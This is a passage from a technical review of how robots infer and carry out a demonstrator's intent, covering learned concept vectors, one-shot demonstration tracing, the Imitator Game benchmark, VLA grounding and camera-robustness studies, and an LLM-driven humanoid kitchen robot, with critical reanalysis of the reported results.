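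A policy written as code can also rely on shortcut cues. The program for folding a towel recognised the towel by its dark-blue colour, the only towel colour in the demonstrations. After one more demonstration, with a light-blue towel, the agent rewrote this part to separate the cloth from the background, and the new program also folded a green towel, although no demonstration had included one. An engineer could find the dependence on colour by reading the code, which had a median length of 320 lines on the RoboTwin tasks, whereas finding it in a neural policy would have taken experiments.

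## Intent as a learned concept

Most systems that use goal conditions or programs need people to define at least part of their vocabulary, such as the predicate for an empty tray or the instruction for grabbing an object. A learned concept needs no such definitions, because it is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network takes as an extra input. However, the network needs training data from many other tasks, and an engineer can't read the vector to check what it stands for.

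### Concepts as energy functions

Mordatch (2018), in *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models*, represented concepts with an energy function. It gives a situation a score of zero if it fits the concept, and a higher score the worse it fits:

E(x, a, w) ≥ 0

Here x is the trajectory of all the objects in a scene, a is a set of weights that picks out the relevant objects, and w is the concept vector. One trained network represents a family of concepts, such as "red", "between" and "furthest from", and w selects one of them.

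The system can solve for any of the three inputs by holding the other two fixed and changing the third in small steps that lower the energy:

1. To learn a concept, it adjusts w until the demonstrations have low energy.
2. To carry out the concept in a new scene, it adjusts the objects' future positions in x.
3. To recognise the concept, it adjusts a until the weights pick out the objects that fit.

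A much simplified version for the table example has a single number w between 0 and 1. If the block ends at position x, the energy is:

E(x, w) = w · (distance from x to the tray)² + (1 − w) · (distance from x to (8,5))²

In the original demonstration, both distances are zero, so every value of w fits perfectly. If the search stops at w = 0.5, the energy on the rearranged table, with the tray at (3,9), is lowest at (5.5, 7), halfway between the tray and its old position. The demonstration is as ambiguous for a learned concept as for any other representation, but a vector can also blend two readings into a result that neither implies. A second demonstration, with the tray at (6,2), has energy 13(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 1. That value sends the block to the tray.

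In Mordatch's system, the numbers in w have no such labels, because the network learns its own encoding. During training, it infers w from five demonstrations, then predicts what happens in a new event where the objects are in different places and may differ in number. Storing the demonstrated coordinates therefore doesn't help unless the concept is a fixed place. The network also compares objects in pairs. A version that processed each object separately could handle colours and positions but not shapes made of several objects.

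Mordatch measured accuracy only for moving to a fixed place, since most other concepts allow many correct answers. A network trained only to recognise this kind of movement could also carry it out, with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.007 for a network trained to do both and 0.621 for an untrained one. The first network was never trained to produce the result, so it must have learned something about the result itself.

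### From a flat world to a simulated arm

In the flat training world, the system could change the objects' positions directly. Mordatch then used the same energy function in a three-dimensional physics simulator, where the agent had to control the joints of a robot arm. As the arm moved, a planner repeatedly simulated possible movements and chose the ones that would lower the energy most. With the objects in a new arrangement, the arm reached a place between two blue ones.

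The transfer works for the same reason that AIRL's state-only reward worked in the altered maze. The energy depends on where things are, not on how they got there, so a different body can lower it with different movements. But the evidence is a single illustrated example, with no success rate. Mordatch also specified by hand how parts of the arm's world corresponded to objects in the flat one, so the system did not have to solve the grounding problem.

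### Running a generator backwards

*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* uses a diffusion model instead of an energy function. This is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case trajectories. The method works like this:

1. Collect many trajectories, each with a concept vector. The researchers made these vectors by passing short task descriptions through a language model.
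2. Add random noise to each trajectory, and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy trajectory, the concept vector and the starting state. In a tenth of cases, use a blank vector, so that the network also learns what trajectories look like in general.
3. Freeze the network.
4. Take a few demonstrations of a new task, without a description. Start from random concept vectors and adjust them until the frozen network predicts the noise in these demonstrations as well as possible.
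5. In a new situation, give the network the learned vectors and the new starting state. Start from pure noise and repeatedly remove the noise the network predicts. This leaves a plan of future states, and a separate planner finds actions that lead from one to the next.

In step 4, the method usually searches for two vectors, c₁ and c₂, and combines their effects:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω₁[ε(c₁) − ε(∅)] + ω₂[ε(c₂) − ε(∅)]

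ε(∅) is the noise the network predicts with a blank vector, and each bracket is the change that one concept makes to this prediction. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set the strength of each concept. The search minimises the squared difference between ε̂ and the noise that was really added. Using two vectors helps a great deal. With only one, accuracy on new ways of arranging shapes fell from 0.77 to 0.49.

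The vectors only have to capture what is specific to the new task, because the frozen network has already learned from varied training data how agents move from different starting states. In the table example, the network would need earlier training on scenes with trays in many places, even if none of them showed a block being slid into a tray.

### Results and failures

The researchers tested the method on several kinds of task, usually with three to five demonstrations of each new concept. In one, the network had learned to place one shape to the right of another or above it, and then had to learn arrangements such as "diagonal". In another, an agent that had learned to go to red objects or to bowls had to learn "red bowl". In the third, a simulated car that had learned to handle motorways, exits, merging lanes and intersections had to learn to cross a roundabout. The table gives the share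 of successful attempts, with new starting states in the last two tests:

| Method | Arranging shapes | Going to the right object | Crossing a roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning with a concept vector | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Network that invents its own concept vectors | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Network that reads the demonstrations directly | – | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Same diffusion model, given a written description | 0.20 | 0.63 | – |
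| Diffusion model with searched vectors | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The lead is less secure than it looks. The reported score for each test comes from the best of five settings for the weights ω. With the worst setting, the scores were 0.61, 0.63 and 0.04, and at least one other method did as well or better in each test. In the second test, the agent had only two objects to choose from, so a random choice would be right about half the time. On the roundabout, the network that produced its own vectors succeeded just as often but crashed more (48% of attempts against 32%).

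Demonstrations conveyed new arrangements far better than written descriptions did. However, the network had seen descriptions of only 12 relations between shapes, so it had little chance to learn what other words meant.

The "red bowl" demonstrations ruled out both "go to the red object" and "go to the bowl", because the other object was sometimes something red that wasn't a bowl and sometimes a bowl of another color.

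Another experiment used a real robot arm. It had learned to push a green circle to an orange triangle on a table, and to place the circle on raised surfaces such as a book. The new task was to push the circle to the triangle on top of a book. After ten demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 55% of 20 trials. With the old concept vector for pushing, it succeeded only 15% of the time and often pushed the book. The demonstrations helped, but this experiment does not show whether searching for a vector uses them better than ordinary fine-tuning would.

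New concepts fail when they are too unlike those the network has already learned. Accuracy was 0.44 for placing three shapes evenly around a circle, which the researchers attribute to how much this concept differs from "right of" and "above". The visual cognitive computer, by contrast, found a program for such a ring. Some simple combinations also failed. Accuracy was 0.32 for putting a square to the right of a circle and a triangle above it, although the network had learned both relations. The researchers suspect that the search sometimes drives a weight to zero or makes it far too large. They have no theory that predicts which new concepts a given network can represent.

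The vectors are also hard to interpret. The two vectors for "red bowl" do not separate cleanly into "red" and "bowl". When used alone, the first led the agent to the red object 42% of the time and to the bowl 66% of the time, while the second led it to the red object 48% of the time and to the bowl 56%. An engineer would have to watch such a system act in many scenes to learn what it had inferred.

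### Keeping the whole demonstration

Compressing a demonstration into a short vector discards most of its detail. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) instead gives the policy π(a | o, d) the entire demonstration d along with the current observation o. After training on many tasks, each with its own demonstrations, the policy should perform a new task from a single demonstration, without further training.

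Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Demonstration Tracing*, point out that researchers had mostly tested such policies in conditions almost identical to the demonstration, where replaying the actions is enough. They wanted a policy that could also handle surprises, such as a truck parked across the demonstrated route. Their network chooses each action in three stages:

1. It compares the current state with every state in the demonstration and gives similar ones more weight.
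2. It uses these weights to average what the demonstrator did in those states.
3. It combines this average with the current state to choose an action.

For example, if three demonstrated states have similarity scores of 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula (softmax) gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy then mostly follows what the demonstrator did in the first state.

Copying alone would not teach the policy to drive around a truck, so Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward at each step is:

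R = 1 − min{ dₛ² + dₐ² / exp(dₛ²), 2 } + bonus

dₛ is the distance from the agent's state to the nearest demonstrated state, and dₐ is the difference between its action and the demonstrator's action there. When the agent is exactly on the demonstrated path, the difference in actions counts in full. One unit away, it counts only 37% as much, which leaves the agent freer to find its own way back. The bonus is large and depends on finishing the task, so it outweighs staying close to the demonstration.

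In the main test, an agent had to reach a target in a maze while seeing only its immediate surroundings. It needed the demonstration to find the route, but could not follow it blindly because obstacles might block the way. The method succeeded 86% of the time in training and 73% of the time with unexpected obstacles, compared with 33% and 16% for a similar policy trained by behavioural cloning. DCRL, another method that combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning, reached 71% and 57%, so practice in simulation probably accounts for much of the advantage over cloning. The agent had practised avoiding similar obstacles, so the "unexpected" ones were new only in the sense that they were absent from the demonstration.

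In four simulated robot-arm tasks with new demonstrations, the method succeeded 85% of the time in normal conditions and 61% of the time with disturbances that could make the arm drop a block. The cloned policy succeeded 11% and 0% of the time, respectively.

Chen and colleagues prove that a single demonstration can be enough if one general skill can always bring the agent back to some later point on the demonstrated path. Such a skill often exists when a parked truck blocks the way, but returning to the path does not help when the goal has moved. Their setting assumes that the target stays the same between demonstration and test. On the rearranged table, the demonstrated path still ends at (8,5), so an agent that returned to it would bring the block to the tray's old position. *OneDemo* (2026) handles a moved goal more directly, using reinforcement learning to edit one successful demonstration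 to fit new object positions.

### Skills shared by people and robots

A robot that learns from a video of a person faces a further difficulty, because the video shows human hands and contains no robot actions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *XSkill*, learn vectors that represent the same skill whether a person or a robot performs it:

1. A network turns short clips of people and robots into vectors and compares each with a fixed set of prototypes, which are reference vectors for different skills.
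2. Each training batch contains clips of only people or only robots, and the training method forces every batch to use all the prototypes. This stops the network from reserving some prototypes for people and others for robots. Nobody has to label the clips or match human ones with robot ones.
3. A diffusion policy learns from robot recordings which actions go with which skill vector.
4. For a new task, the system converts one video of a person into a sequence of skill vectors. Another network compares this sequence with the robot's current view and chooses the next skill.

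Step 4 lets the robot retry a skill that failed or skip one that is no longer necessary, such as switching on a light that is already on. But a sequence of skills is less abstract than a goal. It records that the person opened the oven and then picked up a cloth, but not why. XSkill would therefore probably work when the oven and cloth are elsewhere, and less well when the same goal requires a different skill.

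### The Imitator Game

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested this kind of change directly. In their benchmark, released in August 2026, a robot watches a video of a person doing a task and then has to do the same in its own scene. Four levels make the two scenes increasingly different. The examples come from a video in which a person makes tea with a tea bag:

| Level | Robot's scene | Example | What the robot can still reproduce |
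|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects, same layout | Tea bag on the right, as in the video | The movement |
| L1 | Same objects, new layout | Tea bag in front | The final state of each object |
| L2 | Different objects of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | The task |
| L3 | An object of a different kind | Matcha powder, which the robot must mix instead of steep | The purpose |

L1 changes the movement, and L3 changes the means. L2 lies in between, since a cup with a handle may need a new grip but serves the same function. The robot does not receive the level, so it has to infer how much of the video still applies.

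The dataset contains 11,700 pairs of human and real-robot recordings and another 10,000 pairs with a simulated robot. They cover about 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and laboratories. The same human video can serve all four levels because only the robot's scene changes.

Zhou and colleagues adapted nine models of three types. OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T-N1.6 and π0.5 are VLAs, which take text, so they received a detailed written description of the video. XSkill and UniSkill use skill vectors. UniSkill learns them by predicting future video frames, and does not need to align human and robot videos first. ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT received a vector summarising the video, from one of three image or video networks. The researchers tested all 15 resulting versions in simulation and four of them on a real two-armed robot, where human raters judged from recordings whether each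 attempt had succeeded.

The models first trained on 15, 30 or 45 tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned them on five new tasks, with ten robot demonstrations per task. These are the success rates on the real robot, averaged over the three amounts of earlier training:

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
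| Diffusion Policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that current models have little trouble when objects are moved or swapped for others of the same kind, and that the difficulty begins when the robot has to use an object differently. The data support this conclusion less clearly than the averages suggest.

### Equal training at every level

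The nearly flat line from L0 to L2 shows that the models learned about equally well from demonstrations in each type of scene, not that they can handle layouts they have not trained on. Each level had its own ten demonstrations for fine-tuning, so a model tested at L1 had already trained on robot demonstrations in the rearranged scene. Each task also had only one kind of rearrangement, with small variations in position. Training on the rearranged scenes may be why the results look so much better than those of VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, where the new positions were missing from the training data. Measuring robustness to layout would require fine-tuning the models on L0 alone and then testing them on L1.

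The same fact makes the drop at L3 harder to interpret. The models had trained on the substitute object too, so they did not have to work out its use from the video alone. The video may have misled them by showing an action that no longer fitted, or the substitute objects may have been harder to grip and move. A control test with a human video that matched the L3 scene could separate these explanations.

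The drop also depends heavily on one model. Each model's figure comes from 75 trials, with five trials on each of five tasks at three amounts of earlier training. For a success rate of about 0.4, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, and it may be wider because there were only five tasks. XSkill's fall from 0.56 to 0.29, which leaves it about level with the other models at L3, is unlikely to be chance. But the average of the other three models falls only from 0.33 to 0.29, which could easily be chance.

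This fits the expectation that a sequence of skills is less useful when the task requires a different skill. But on five tasks from the earlier training data, XSkill's success rate fell only from 0.63 at L2 to 0.57 at L3, while the average of the other three fell from about 0.51 to 0.33. L3 was harder in both tests, but not consistently for the same models.

In simulation, L2 was the hardest level on the new tasks after fine-tuning, with average success rates of 0.58, 0.55, 0.37 and 0.54 from L0 to L3. Zhou and colleagues explain that the simulated L2 scenes also required the robot to use its other arm, and that it could often handle the simulated L3 objects in a familiar way. This is plausible, but the real-robot trials are then the only evidence that L3 is especially difficult.

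### New tasks without fine-tuning

Without the ten demonstrations, the models usually failed. Their best success rate on new tasks in simulation was 13%. The paper's abstract gives this as an upper limit for every model, but it applies only to simulation. On the real robot, XSkill succeeded 29% of the time. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, since a program judged the simulated attempts, although people largely agreed with the program when they scored the same attempts. It is unclear how the researchers scored the real-robot attempts without fine-tuning, because their breakdown of the human comparisons includes none of those attempts.

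L3 was no harder than the other levels in this test. Averaged over the four models, real-robot success was 0.21 at L0 and L1, 0.17 at L2 and 0.22 at L3. This counts against the idea that using an object differently is the main barrier, at least for models that have not yet learned the basic task. The models also had little ability to transfer a task even when the robot's scene matched the video.

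Training on more tasks helped the models that received a visual representation of the video. Going from 15 to 45 tasks raised XSkill's success rate from 0.24 to 0.33, ACT's from 0.22 to 0.30 and Diffusion Policy's from 0.19 to 0.25. π0.5, which received a written description, stayed at about 0.04. Models that had trained more before fine-tuning also did better afterward at every level. Average success rose from 0.23 to 0.36 at L3 and from 0.31 to 0.49 at L2, so L3 still trailed L2.

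### Using the video without inferring its purpose

A model could score well on familiar tasks by recognising the scene and ignoring the video. Zhou and colleagues tested for this in simulation by swapping the video for one of an unrelated or a similar task. With a similar task's video, success fell from 0.79 to 0.31 for XSkill, from 0.81 to 0.31 for ACT, from 0.73 to 0.15 for π0.5 (which received the task's description instead), and from 0.67 to 0.03 for Diffusion Policy. The models clearly used the demonstration, although XSkill and ACT still finished nearly a third of the tasks with the wrong video. But a model can use a video to identify which of its known tasks to perform without working out what the person wanted.

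None of the nine models was designed to infer intent from human videos in changed scenes. The researchers also froze the networks that processed the videos and descriptions, and trained only the parts that produced actions. This made the comparison fairer and greatly reduced the computation it needed, but it prevented the models from learning better representations of the demonstrations. In early trials, unfreezing these networks improved both the VLAs and the video-based models by similar amounts. The results therefore show how well existing models can adapt to this problem, but are only weak evidence of how well a system built for it could do.

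π0.5 comes closest to a test of giving a robot the intent directly, because the description it received stated the purpose of the task in words. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with ones written entirely by people, its success on familiar tasks hardly changed, so poor wording is an unlikely cause of its failures. Yet it succeeded only 28% of the time at L3. The description also listed the person's movements, which may have been misleading when the robot had to use a different object.

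Many failures had little to do with the purpose of the task. Grippers closed before they reached the object, did not descend far enough, or let go too early. In one task, the robot had to put a remote control away in a substitute container. Several models found and grasped the remote but put it in the wrong place, did not lift it high enough, or dropped it before reaching the container.

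## From the right intent to the right movement

A robot that knows the goal still has to ground it by finding the tray in the scene, and then produce a movement that suits this arrangement.

On the rearranged table, a robot with the goal "block in the tray" can fail at either step. If it mistakes a chopping board for the tray, or heads for the tray's old position, it slides the block neatly to the wrong place. If it finds the tray but pushes at the wrong angle, the block ends up beside it. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

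P(success) = P(right goal) × P(right target | right goal) × P(right movement | right goal and target)

If each is 0.8, the robot succeeds about 51% of the time. Perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's intent would raise this only to 64%.

### Close to the right object

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured how far VLAs get before they fail. They used 50 simulated tasks, mostly of the form "put the carrot on the plate", and introduced unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and irrelevant items. They recorded three things: whether the gripper ever came within a small radius of the correct object ("intention"), whether it ever grasped that object, and whether the robot finished the task. These are the averages, in per cent:

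| Model | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, without earlier robot training | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Small | 31.5 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

The fine-tuned π0 usually got close to the right object but finished less than a third of the tasks. If it had always approached the right object but completed the later steps at the same rate, its success rate would have risen only to 36%.

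Fang and colleagues conclude that pretrained vision-language models give robots good intentions that often do not lead to accurate movements. However, most of this gap between intention and movement existed before they changed the tasks, because the fine-tuned π0 was already not very good at the movements. On the unaltered tasks, it approached the right object 99.0% of the time and succeeded 47.6% of the time, a gap of 51 points, compared with 54 points across all the tasks.

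The word "intention" also overstates what the measure shows. A gripper that passes close to the carrot by accident counts as having the right intention, and approaching a carrot does not show that the model knows what to do with it. The measure is closer to a test of grounding. Even on that test, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object only 38.9% of the time when the researchers combined indirect wording with a misleading object, for example by asking for a rabbit's favourite vegetable with a toy rabbit on the table.

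The grasping results suggest that the models had not learned grasping as a separate skill. For the same object, the grasp rate varied by up to 40 points depending on where the robot had to put it. The models also generally grasped a coke can more reliably than a carrot, although their fine-tuning data contained carrots and no coke cans.

### When the target has moved

Fang and colleagues changed objects and words but did not specifically test new positions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested new positions in *Ground, Guide, Act* by helping VLAs with one part of the task at a time. They divided picking and placing into four stages: reaching the object, grasping it, carrying it and putting it down. A controller that knew the true positions took over some stages, and the unchanged VLA did the rest.

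With objects in new positions, π0.5 lifted the correct one in 42.3% of attempts. When the controller first moved the open gripper above that object, the success rate rose to 93.1%. So the model could still grasp, but it had mostly been going to the wrong place.

With that help, π0.5 still completed only 42.3% of attempts, because it also had trouble carrying the object to its destination. Help with both reaching and carrying raised success to 68.5%. Even with the true positions, also helping it put the object down raised success only to 71.5%.

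Zhang and colleagues' correction to π0.5, described earlier, had a similar result. It raised the share of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the moved target from 22.0% to 52.6%. The success rate was about three quarters of this share both before and after the correction, so the model handled the additional objects about as well as those it had reached before.

Zhang and colleagues also traced when π0 lost the ability to locate a named object. The vision-language model that π0 and π0.5 share has this ability. π0 lost it during its general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO, whereas π0.5 kept it.

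VLAs can still choose the wrong object despite Fang and colleagues' high intention scores. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the earlier finding that policies asked for a different object in a familiar scene mostly pick up the original one, although the new wording did affect calculations inside the networks. Fang and colleagues seldom tested instructions that directly conflicted with a familiar task, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

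A policy can also adjust its movement to what it sees while pursuing the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues observed one that chose the wrong object but then followed it to its new position.

Zheng and colleagues used their findings to build a system in which GPT-6 Astra, a general model that accepts images, marks the target and destination in two camera views. The system calculates their positions from the two lines of sight, and a controller moves the gripper between them. A fine-tuned π0.5 takes over for grasping and releasing. On LIBERO-PRO, the success rate with moved objects rose from 22.2% to 47.5%. Controllers written for particular tasks raised it to 80.5%.

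These gains are not strictly zero-shot with respect to configuration, because Zheng and colleagues first ran trials on the altered tasks to decide when to use the extra help. It could interfere where π0.5 already did well.

### The right target but the wrong distance

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 LIBERO tasks outside the models' fine-tuning data. Each model chose the wrong object or misread a description such as "the middle bowl" on about 72% of the instructions it failed. On another 22% to 23%, it reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force. On the rest, it finished one step and abandoned the next. One person assigned all the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but movement errors were clearly a minority of failures on these new instructions.

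When Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, π0.5 still went for the right object in pick-and-place tasks, but its grasps missed. They let a person watch a failed attempt and write a one-sentence correction, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model turned the sentence into a direction, an approximate size and a time window, and the system added the resulting small adjustment to π0.5's movements.

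Successes rose from 10 out of 30 to all 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one. The sentence contained nothing about the purpose of the task, which the robot evidently did not need to know. But the robot never folded a shirt or stacked boxes successfully, with or without a correction, because it lost track of the steps.

The correction works only when the error is nearly the same each time. Kwon and colleagues needed a new sentence for each set of ten trials that had failed. In a simulated microwave task, applying one correction to all 50 attempts fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

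### Separating where from what

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a small VLA called w2VLA, short for "where-what-VLA". It receives each command in two parts, a skill such as "rotate 90°" and an object such as "banana", and keeps them separate inside the network:

1. A frozen vision-language network compares the object's name with every patch of the camera image. The result is a heatmap of where the object probably is.
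2. A second frozen network extracts general visual features. During training, the researchers hide these features half the time, so that the policy cannot rely too heavily on an object's appearance.
3. The policy starts from the robot's recent positions. It adjusts its internal description of them using the visual features, then the heatmap ("where"), and finally the skill ("what").
4. It outputs a series of movements.

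The adjustments for where and what both have this form:

h′ = γ(σ) ⊙ h + β(σ)

Here h is a list of numbers describing the robot's state, and σ represents either the heatmap or the skill. A small network computes the scaling factors γ and the shifts β from σ, and ⊙ multiplies γ and h number by number. The same skill can therefore act on whichever place the heatmap marks.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. In one scenario, the demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. The researchers then told the robot to rotate the banana. Each attempt could earn one point for choosing the right object, one for the right behaviour and one for finishing the task. Across four such scenarios, w2VLA scored 91.7% of the possible points on the new combinations, compared with 38.2% for π0.5 and 30.6% for OTTER, a VLA that also uses a frozen vision-language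 network. All three scored at least 93% on the combinations they had trained on.

The two weaker models mostly chose the right object and then did the wrong thing with it, which scores 33%. When told to rotate the banana, they moved it back, as in the demonstrations. The order of the steps also mattered. In one scenario, w2VLA's score on new combinations fell from 94.4% to 55.6% when the policy processed the skill before the location.

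The network has no separate component for adapting a skill to an object's shape. With unfamiliar objects, w2VLA carried out the right skill every time, but it finished fewer tasks because some shapes needed a different movement. A bottle, for instance, needs a different grip from a mug. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest adding a "how" component to handle these differences.

### Knowing the location is not enough

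The researchers also trained one w2VLA policy on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. Grounding failed completely at first. Many of LIBERO's simulated objects look nothing like what their names describe (the cream cheese is a plain blue box). In the ten tasks with named grocery items, the heatmap's peak missed the target in all 3,775 steps. So the researchers gave the policy the true outlines of the relevant objects from the simulator.

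This makes w2VLA's scores too favourable as a forecast for a real robot. But it also makes the test unusually informative, because the policy received both the correct skill and the correct locations. The table gives success rates in per cent, with π0.5, which received no such help, for comparison:

| Change | w2VLA | Points lost | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | – | 96.9 |
| Wording | 88.6 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
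| Image noise | 88.1 | 0.5 | 86.7 |
| Background | 87.5 | 1.1 | 95.2 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 1.6 | 96.1 |
| Layout | 67.3 | 21.3 | 86.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.9 | 28.7 | 76.6 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 |

Changes in appearance did almost no harm, and rewording the instructions did none. A separate language model converted each reworded instruction into the same two-part command before the policy received it.

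The 21.3-point loss when the layout changes is more serious. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that poor localisation cannot explain it, so it must reflect a limited ability to adapt movements to new positions. They are probably mostly right, but the heatmap marks an object and its destination in the same way, so some failures may come from confusing the two. π0.5, a much larger model trained on many more robot movements, lost only about 11 points even though it had to find the objects by itself.

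### When the camera moves

The policy collapsed to 9.8% even though the heatmap still marked the right objects. It had learned to convert places in the image into arm movements in a way that was correct only for the original camera. OTTER, which doesn't use such a heatmap, stayed between 43% and 49%.

Suppose a camera looks straight down at the rearranged table, where the tray is 8 units up from the block. If someone turns the camera by 15 degrees, the direction from the block to the tray turns by the same angle in the image. A robot that still uses the old conversion, and doesn't correct its course on the way, slides the block 8 units in a direction that is off by 15 degrees. The block stops about 2.1 units from the tray, even though the robot had the right goal and had detected the tray.

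Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, have the network estimate the camera's orientation separately:

Δp_robot = R Δp_camera

Δp_camera is the movement as seen from the camera, and R is the rotation that converts it into the robot's directions. The network predicts both from one image. In the example, a correct R would turn the movement back by 15 degrees, so the block would reach the tray.

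In simulation, this raised π0's success rate from unfamiliar viewpoints from 33.2% to 51.4%, although these lay between viewpoints it had trained on. On a real arm, success rose from 53.3% to 68.0% with the camera turned 5 degrees, but only from 16.0% to 29.3% with it turned 15 degrees.

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo et al., 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and alters the image instead. A second network redraws each image from the training camera's viewpoint in real time. In simulation, this raised π0.5's success rate with a moved camera from 69.9% to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for training π0.5 on many viewpoints. However, the method requires knowing exactly where both cameras are, which is unrealistic if someone has just knocked one out of place.

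Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, change the training instead. They render the same moment of a demonstration from two viewpoints and add a penalty when the policy responds differently:

L = L_imitation + λ ‖v_moved − v_original‖²

The two v terms are the policy's outputs for the two images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a moved camera, π0.5 succeeded 16.8% of the time after training on one viewpoint, 79.8% after training on the paired images, and 87.2% after training on the paired images with the penalty. Most of the gain came from training on more viewpoints. These scores are not comparable with Heo and colleagues', because Huang and colleagues blocked the camera on the robot's wrist to isolate the effect of the main one. On a real robot with the camera in an unfamiliar position, the method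 raised the success rate from 53.3% to 74.4%.

None of these three methods represents what the demonstrator wanted. They work because the correct movement stays the same when only the camera moves. The penalty would not work for a moved tray, because different images then require different movements. When Huang and colleagues deliberately applied the penalty to images of different situations, success fell to 25.8%.

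### A kitchen robot with five skills

A general model that is good at deciding what to do could be connected to a trained controller that is good at moving. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this at Stanford with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. GPT-6 Astra decides what to do next and calls one of five ready-made skills: walk to a place, pick up an object, put it down, open a drawer, or take something out of a drawer.

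The robot first explores the kitchen and records images, distances and its own positions. Astra uses these to build a simulated copy of the room, which helps it keep track of things outside the robot's view. When a person asks for something, Astra chooses a skill and a target, checks the outcome, and decides what to do next. The skills can also correct small errors and retry by themselves.

Huh and colleagues show the robot doing two tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen, without training the system on any data from it. In the first, the robot gathers coffee bags on the island and throws away spoiled cartons of milk and orange juice. In the second, a person says they have forgotten their medicine. The robot finds the right drawer from its stored images, hands over the medicine, and throws away a carton.

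The project page presents these runs as videos without success rates, so they show that the system can work but not how often. The robot also receives its goals in words. It has to fill in some details, such as where the medicine is, but it does not infer a purpose from a demonstration. A system that did could use the same five skills to achieve that purpose.

*EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for walking. GPT-6 Astra points to a destination on an overhead map, a conventional planner finds a collision-free path, and a controller follows it. In the demonstration, a G1 robot found a bed, walked to a fruit and vegetable area, and returned to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights.

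General models still have trouble controlling a robot's movements directly. In Anthropic's own tests, frontier models could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy. They are improving quickly, though. The best of them, Mythos Preview, scored 0.389 on a combined measure, compared with 0.115 for the older Opus 4. Kwon and colleagues cite an early evaluation in which the newer GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. The model often seemed to understand the task but misjudged the height of a lift, the angle of approach or the timing of a correction.

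### Which changes an intent layer can absorb

An intent layer is whatever part of a system holds the goal and chooses the steps, such as the planner in an earlier section or Astra in HomeBody. How much it helps depends on whether a change affects what the robot should do or only how to do it. On the example table, the work divides up like this:

| Change | What the intent layer contributes | What perception and control must do |
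|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth or lamp | Nothing new | Recognise the block and tray |
| Camera moves | Nothing new | Relate the image to the arm again |
| Block becomes heavier | Nothing new | Push harder |
| Tray moves | Keeps the tray as the target, not its old position | Find the tray and produce a new movement |
| Cup in the tray | Adds the step of removing it | Notice, grasp and lift the cup |
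| Tray full, empty box beside it | Chooses the box | Recognise the box and reach it |
| Tray gets a high rim | Replaces sliding with lifting | Judge the rim's height, grasp the block and lift it over |

A moved tray is the most common kind of layout change. Here the intent layer makes a small but essential contribution by preventing the robot from treating (8,5) as the goal. The robot must still find the tray and move well, and w2VLA lost 21 points at this stage even though it had the locations.

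The intent layer helps much more with the means changes in the last three rows, but it can only choose steps that the robot can carry out. HomeBody could remove a cup by combining skills it already has. If a robot can only slide things, inferring that the block should be lifted over the rim doesn't help.

The intent layer can also make up for some poor movements by detecting a failure and trying again. If a grasp works 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. But retrying won't help if the robot's base has moved and every grasp misses by the same 2 cm.

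## Whether varied data does the same job

The main alternative to representing intent is to train on so many layouts that a new one resembles those in the training data. The policy still imitates the demonstrations without extracting a goal from them. This approach has produced some of the best results in unfamiliar homes.

### How variety rules out wrong policies

If the tray on the example table is in a different place in every demonstration, "always slide right" gets most of the recorded actions wrong, so training pushes the network towards a policy that depends on where the tray is. Shortcut cues stop predicting the demonstrator's actions for the same reason, and the varied demonstrations rule out wrong readings of the task, as the second demonstration did.

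Suppose a wrong reading leads to different behaviour from the right one in a share p of all kitchens. The chance that it still fits the data after demonstrations in k randomly chosen kitchens is:

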